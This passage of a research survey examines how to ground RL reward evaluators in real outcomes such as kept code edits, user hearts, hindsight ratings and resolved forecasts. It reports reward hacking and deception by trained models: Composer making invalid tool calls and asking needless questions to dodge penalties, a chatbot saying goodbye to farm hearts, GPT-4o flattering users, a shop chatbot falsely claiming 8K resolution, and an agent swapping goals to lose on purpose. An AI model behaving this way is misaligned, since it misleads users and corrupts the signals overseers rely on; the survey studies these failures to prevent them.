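Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that rule out this kind of steering. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change the reward function it expects to learn. That is, the sum

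Σ P(history | policy) · (average reward function learned from that history)

over all possible histories is the same for every policy. The second condition is stricter. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not alter:

P(reward function | history) = Σ P(reward function | world) · P(world | history)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds. If the parents always agree, asking either one simply reveals which goal is right, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child expects the same mixture of goals from both. The process is then unriggable, but the choice of parent can still determine which goal the child adopts.

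Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still lead to bad behavior. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two goals so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will swap them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

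In a small simulated grid, agents also learned to avoid information. When both parents would have said "doctor", an agent that asked neither remained uncertain whether its goal was doctor or banker. It went straight to the banker's money and calculated its reward as 4.9, when its reward under the correct goal was −0.1.

The proposed remedy is to define the reward by what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy, which in the grid was always to ask the mother. With this change, the agent could no longer gain by choosing whom to ask, and it went directly to the right goal when it could already predict her answer.

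How far the objection applies to current training depends on what the policy optimises. PPO and GRPO train the policy to raise the current evaluator's score and give it no credit for raising the next evaluator's scores, so they do not directly reward the child's strategy. Gauthier and colleagues show that harmful feedback loops can still arise without planning. An agent has a direct incentive to influence later labels when its return covers a period in which its actions affect them, such as when the labels are feedback from users it talks to.

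Gauthier and colleagues want the policy to account for future retraining, while Armstrong and colleagues consider this dangerous, because they make different assumptions about the labels. In Gauthier and colleagues' model, labellers always report an answer's true quality, so a far-sighted policy accounts for the fact that they will expose an overrated answer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the agent can affect which verdict it receives. Developers can reduce that influence by choosing the labellers and prompts independently of the policy, while still labelling its latest answers, but they can't easily remove it. Armstrong and colleagues argue that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and retraining an evaluator in response to problems is such a modification.

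## Which real outcomes can ground an evaluator, and how far can they be trusted?

In the coding runs, unit tests supplied labels that did not depend on any judge, and refitting a weak reward model on them kept it useful. Open-ended work rarely has such tests, but a developer can use real outcomes as labels, such as whether a programmer keeps an agent's edit, a shopper returns a television, or an experiment works. Some of these outcomes make much better labels than others.

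| Outcome | Delay | Noise | Coverage | Can the policy influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to an answer, such as a thumbs-up | Seconds | High, since few users react | Any chat, but mostly emotional ones | Easily, by flattery |
| What the user does next, such as keeping an edit | Up to about an hour | High for a single answer | Work done inside the product | Yes, by avoiding risky work |
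| Live comparison of two versions | A week or more | Low with enough users | The whole product, but no labels for single answers | Yes, by changing what users ask |
| Rating after the result is known | Days to years | Moderate | Advice with a result the user can check | Less easily, since the result exposes false claims |
| Carrying out a plan | Weeks to months | Moderate | Plans that someone can afford to carry out | With difficulty |
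| Resolved events | A day to several weeks | High for one event, low over thousands | Questions with a public answer | Hardly, unless people act on the forecasts |

The last column matters because an outcome that the policy can produce without doing good work is just another proxy reward.

### Edits that users keep

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding agent Composer on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, checks the new version on benchmarks and releases it. Users typically respond within an hour of an edit, so nearly all the training data comes from the version being trained. The main reason for using live sessions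 is that a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer.

Cursor tested an improved version of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users at the same time. With the improved version, edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues report no margins of error.

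Composer also learned two ways to protect its reward without doing better work. The agent acts by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a real attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time. The attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call carries no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

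In the other exploit, the agent learned to avoid risky edits by asking needless clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from its edits, and it received no penalty for code it did not write. Asking for clarification is sometimes appropriate, so no single question was proof of a problem. But Cursor noticed that the editing rate was falling sharply and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users want their work done and each exploit in effect becomes a bug report. That is true only if someone finds the exploit. Neither of these exploits lowered the reward, and Cursor noticed the needless questions because it was also monitoring the editing rate. The persistence figure has a similar weakness, since an agent that attempts only safe edits will have a larger share of them kept.

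### Hearts, thumbs and engagement

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used a simpler signal, the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a response. Only about 0.1% of responses get one. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, and across ten versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which live users gave hearts. None of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts.

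They then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy on helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts together, and tested it on live users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart rate | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The policy trained with the highest weight on predicted hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. The reward model correctly predicted that real users would leave more hearts, but hearts were a poor measure of usefulness.

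Sparse signals are also noisy. A million responses receive only about 1,000 hearts, and the 95% interval for the 9.7% gain runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may send many.

OpenAI had a more public failure with a similar signal. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with other changes, this weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

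A weighted sum makes this easy to do by accident. Suppose a frank answer gets 0.7 from the primary reward and 0.5 from the thumbs reward, while a flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.9. With 20% of the weight on thumbs, the frank answer wins by 0.66 to 0.58. With 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.66 to 0.62, although neither signal has changed. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights.)

OpenAI's update looked good in offline tests, and the users who tried it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to trust the users' reactions. It finished the release on a Friday and was restoring the previous version by the following Monday.

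The A/B test offered little protection because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are close to what the new reward measured. It is uncertain how much of the problem the thumbs signal caused, since OpenAI released several changes together and calls its explanation an early assessment.

Live tests catch some failures. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta chatbot for social conversation. Before a full release, each later version was tested against the current one for about a week, with each typically receiving 10% of traffic. For version 12, the new answers won 70.7% of comparisons under the reward model trained on user conversations, above the usual 50–65%. But the share of users who engaged barely moved (+0.05%), and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Under a second reward model, trained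 on internal conversations, the new answers won only 43.7% of comparisons. The developers now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two reward models, as a sign of overoptimisation.

That live test exposed a bad evaluator, but engagement is itself an imperfect goal. A chatbot that flatters people may also keep them talking.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users also change, as they learn what a model is good at and adjust their requests. Suppose the old version of an assistant succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, and users send equal numbers of each. Its overall success rate is 65%. The new version succeeds on only 88% of easy requests and 38% of hard ones, but it discourages people from trying hard requests, so 80% of what they send is easy. Its overall success rate is 78%. An A/B test would favour the new version, even though it is worse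 at both kinds of request. A test could also undervalue a better model, because users may need time to discover what it can do.

Recommender systems have large amounts of data on users' behaviour, which can be compared directly with a reward model as a training signal. In one set of live results in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), training a video recommender on users' own behaviour raised watch time by 0.610%, slightly more than the 0.537% from training on a reward model. A hybrid of the two raised it by only 0.118%.

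*AgentX* (2026) uses live A/B results to decide which of an AI system's code changes to a recommender to keep. A change that improves the main result can still be rejected if it fails separate guardrail metrics. This kind of veto is harder to weaken by accident than a term in a weighted sum. For example, if the frank and flattering answers above had to reach 0.6 on the primary reward before thumbs ratings counted, the flattering answer would lose no matter how much weight those ratings had.

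### Satisfaction before and after the result

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the same incident, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and plans to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The two can differ because a person who rates advice immediately is predicting how well it will work, and the advice itself influences that prediction.

Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television and none of the three on sale is 8K. One chatbot says so, and the shopper buys nothing, which has a value of 0. Another chatbot claims that one of them is 8K, and the shopper, who is 95% sure that this is true, buys it. The shopper values a suitable television at 0.8 and an unsuitable one at −1. The real value of the purchase is therefore −1, but at first it seems to be worth 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.71, so immediate ratings would favour the chatbot that lied.

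In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulated shop. The chatbot knows the features and prices of three products, and the user has one requirement and has to ask the chatbot about it. The user's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough gives 0.8.

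Training Llama-2-7B on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction, but true utility fell below zero. The trained chatbot said that products had 8K resolution when they did not.

Their remedy is to delay the rating. After the conversation, the user decides what to buy, a *world model* simulates the result, and the evaluator rates the chatbot given that result. Training the chatbot this way improved both satisfaction and true utility. Experiments with restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results.

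Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, each of whom used one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the chatbot before and after the stage when buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before (1–5) | Rating after (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

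The ratings before the result could not separate the two chatbots. The ratings after it did so clearly.

Much of the hindsight was artificial. In training, a 70-billion-parameter language model played the user, simulated the result and gave the rating. The study used real participants, but they made hypothetical purchases, so none of them had to live with a bad one. The chatbots' answers had also been written in advance.

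Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even with an inaccurate world model, provided that the chatbot's words cannot affect the simulated result. This condition removes the incentive to mislead the evaluator about what will happen, but training can still reward the chatbot for steering users towards choices that the world model overrates. If the world model wrongly predicted that a certain diet cures migraines, training would favour recommending that diet. There was little room for such errors in the shop, where a list of product features settles whether a purchase was suitable, but medical and career advice have no such list.

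### Research ideas before and after execution

The experts in Goel and colleagues' study compared research plans that nobody had carried out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how much such judgments change once the proposed research is done.

One study randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for a new way to prompt language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as datasets but not the core method. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then scored the finished projects. An earlier panel had scored the ideas alone, using nearly the same form.

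| Score (1–10) | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones on all four measures. An evaluator trained on the scores given before execution would have learned that AI ideas were more effective by 1.2 points, which the experiments did not support. The human ideas scored higher on average after execution, but with only 43 projects the difference was not statistically significant.

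Scores before execution were also weak predictors of scores afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those that had seemed most exciting tended to be somewhat less exciting once finished.

Before execution, many reviewers assumed an idea would work when they scored it. After execution, nearly all reviewers discussed the measured results. They also found missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs, which reviewers of the ideas alone had rarely mentioned. Some faults arose from unrealistic plans. One AI idea proposed having native speakers rate the outputs, and an early reviewer praised this as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an LLM judge instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. The same kind of replacement happened in six projects based on AI ideas and none based on human ideas, but excluding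 those six did not change the main result.

These findings make it risky to read the 70% preference for the trained policy's plans as a forecast of results. They don't overturn the preference itself, because language models wrote the plans on both sides of that comparison. The size of the gap may be different for newer models, and prompting ideas are only a small part of research. Even after execution, the final measure was still reviewers' opinions, though they were better informed.

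The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of work. At that rate, carrying out one plan for each of Goel and colleagues' 6,872 machine-learning goals would take about 700,000 hours. Si and colleagues suggest using coding agents to carry out the work, or training a model on past results to predict how well an idea will work. Such a model would take little effort to use, but like other learned evaluators, it would need checks when the ideas change.

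### Events that resolve

Forecasting needs no one to carry out a plan. The policy reads the news and states a probability p that an event will happen. The developer waits for the outcome z, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and can then use the negative Brier score as the reward:

reward = −(p − z)²

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 0.7 earns −0.09 if it happens and −0.49 if it does not, which averages −0.21. A forecast of 0.5 averages −0.25, and a forecast of 1 averages −0.30. In general, if the true chance is q,

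average reward = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q)

The last part is the same for every forecast, so the policy does best by reporting p = q. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

One outcome can also label many answers. A single event provides a reward for every forecast of it, whereas a user who sees one of eight possible answers reacts only to that one.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) avoided waiting for outcomes by using events that had already happened. They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions about politics, economics and companies. They gave the model only news from before a cutoff date, and every event happened after its original training data ended. A separate language model determined the outcomes from later news, without access to the forecasts.

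For the reward, they used another proper scoring rule, the log score:

reward = z · log p + (1 − z) · log(1 − p)

The logarithmic reward penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier reward does. A forecast of 0.99 for an event that does not happen receives −4.6 rather than −0.98.

On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and cut its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. An untrained model with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 on the Brier measure. The original model was a weak starting point, barely better than answering 50% to every question, but it clearly learned something from outcomes. The developers discarded events that a second model could not settle with confidence, so the results apply mainly to clear-cut events.

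*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with web search to forecast events that had not yet happened. Every evening at 20:00, the agents received 500 questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. The system stored their forecasts, then looked up the outcomes at 20:30 the next evening, calculated the Brier rewards and updated the agents. Over eight days, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters generally became more accurate and better calibrated.

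On average, 35.65% of the outcomes were unavailable at the scheduled time, because reports were late or events were postponed or cancelled. The system dropped those questions, which biases training towards events that resolve on time. The agents could also look up prediction markets, where people bet on events, so part of their improvement may come from learning to find and copy the odds.

### Luck and distorted scores

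A proper scoring rule favours honest probabilities only on average. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) illustrates this with a die. The right forecast for rolling a six is 1/6, but when a six comes up, a forecast of 1 earns the highest reward. Over six rolls with one six, the total Brier penalty is 0.83 for forecasting 1/6 each time, 1 for forecasting 0, and 5 for forecasting 1. Luck averages out over many events, but the policy has to learn from small batches.

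Levy tested how much random outcomes harm training, using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One version used the answer itself as the target. Another used it as a probability, so a problem with the answer 40 had a target of 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise. After 512 examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the actual answers got about 75% right. With random outcomes it got about 65%, no better than the 67.5% from rewarding only the correct format. In a test on real events, models trained on outcomes ended up forecasting 50% for everything.

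Training on prediction-market prices worked better. A price is less noisy than a single outcome, but it is a crowd's forecast, so the policy may also learn the crowd's mistakes.

In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation weakens the outcome-based results. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that this step makes policies overconfident about chance events. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. In large groups, training no longer pulls forecasts towards the true chance q(k) of outcome k, but towards a value proportional to

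q(k) / σ(k)

where σ(k) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards when outcome k occurs.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and half the forecasts in a group are 0.7 and half are 0.9. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If it does not, they are −0.49 and −0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The formula gives a weight of 0.8/0.04 = 20 to the event happening and 0.2/0.16 = 1.25 to it not happening, so training pushes forecasts towards 20/21.25, or 94%, instead of 80%. Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation, as Turtel and colleagues did, avoids this distortion.

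Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model. Dividing by the standard deviation made the Brier and log scores progressively worse, but the accuracy of the model's top choice stayed about the same, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

Without the division, training lowered the Brier score on 230 later events from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes and can reach 2. The policy forecast each training event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 examples. Training with only one date per event gave a score of 0.668. The trained model's forecasts were still much less accurate than the prediction-market crowd's.

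To find the source of the gain, they gave the original and trained models the same articles. The trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Using the articles the trained model had found improved either model's score by only 0.01 to 0.02, so most of the gain came from stating better probabilities rather than from better research.

### Which open-ended tasks have a comparable outcome?

A forecast is unusually easy to grade because it is a single number that can be compared with what happens. In most open-ended tasks, only part of the work can be checked this way.

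Software is among the better cases. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a model to build interactive web applications. An application with an invalid format or faulty source code scores 0, one that would fail when run scores 0.1, and one that passes these checks scores more than 0.2, depending on a rubric. An application judged broken therefore can't outscore one judged to work, however good it looks. However, the system infers from the code whether an application would run, so even this check is a prediction. Opening the application in a browser would show whether it actually works, but the rest of the reward would still depend on the rubric and its gaps.

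A research plan could include forecasts, such as that a method will improve accuracy by at least two points. Carrying out the plan would then show whether the forecast was right, and a proper scoring rule could reward honest estimates. The score would not measure whether the question was worth asking, and a policy could score well by proposing experiments with obvious results. None of these studies tested the idea.

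It can be hard to tell what effect advice had. A patient may recover despite bad advice or get worse despite good advice, and the result may take years to appear. A developer could randomly assign people to different versions of a system and compare average results. That would ground the choice between versions in real outcomes, but it would not show whether any individual answer was good, and it would raise ethical problems when the advice is risky.

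For a short story, readers' reactions are the outcome. Asking readers a month later whether they remember the story might reduce the advantage of effects that impress only briefly, but it would still measure taste.

Long agent tasks may become easier to ground. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents work for hours without supervision, user feedback will become rarer but clearer, because people will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Having fewer labels would make it harder to keep releasing a new version every five hours.
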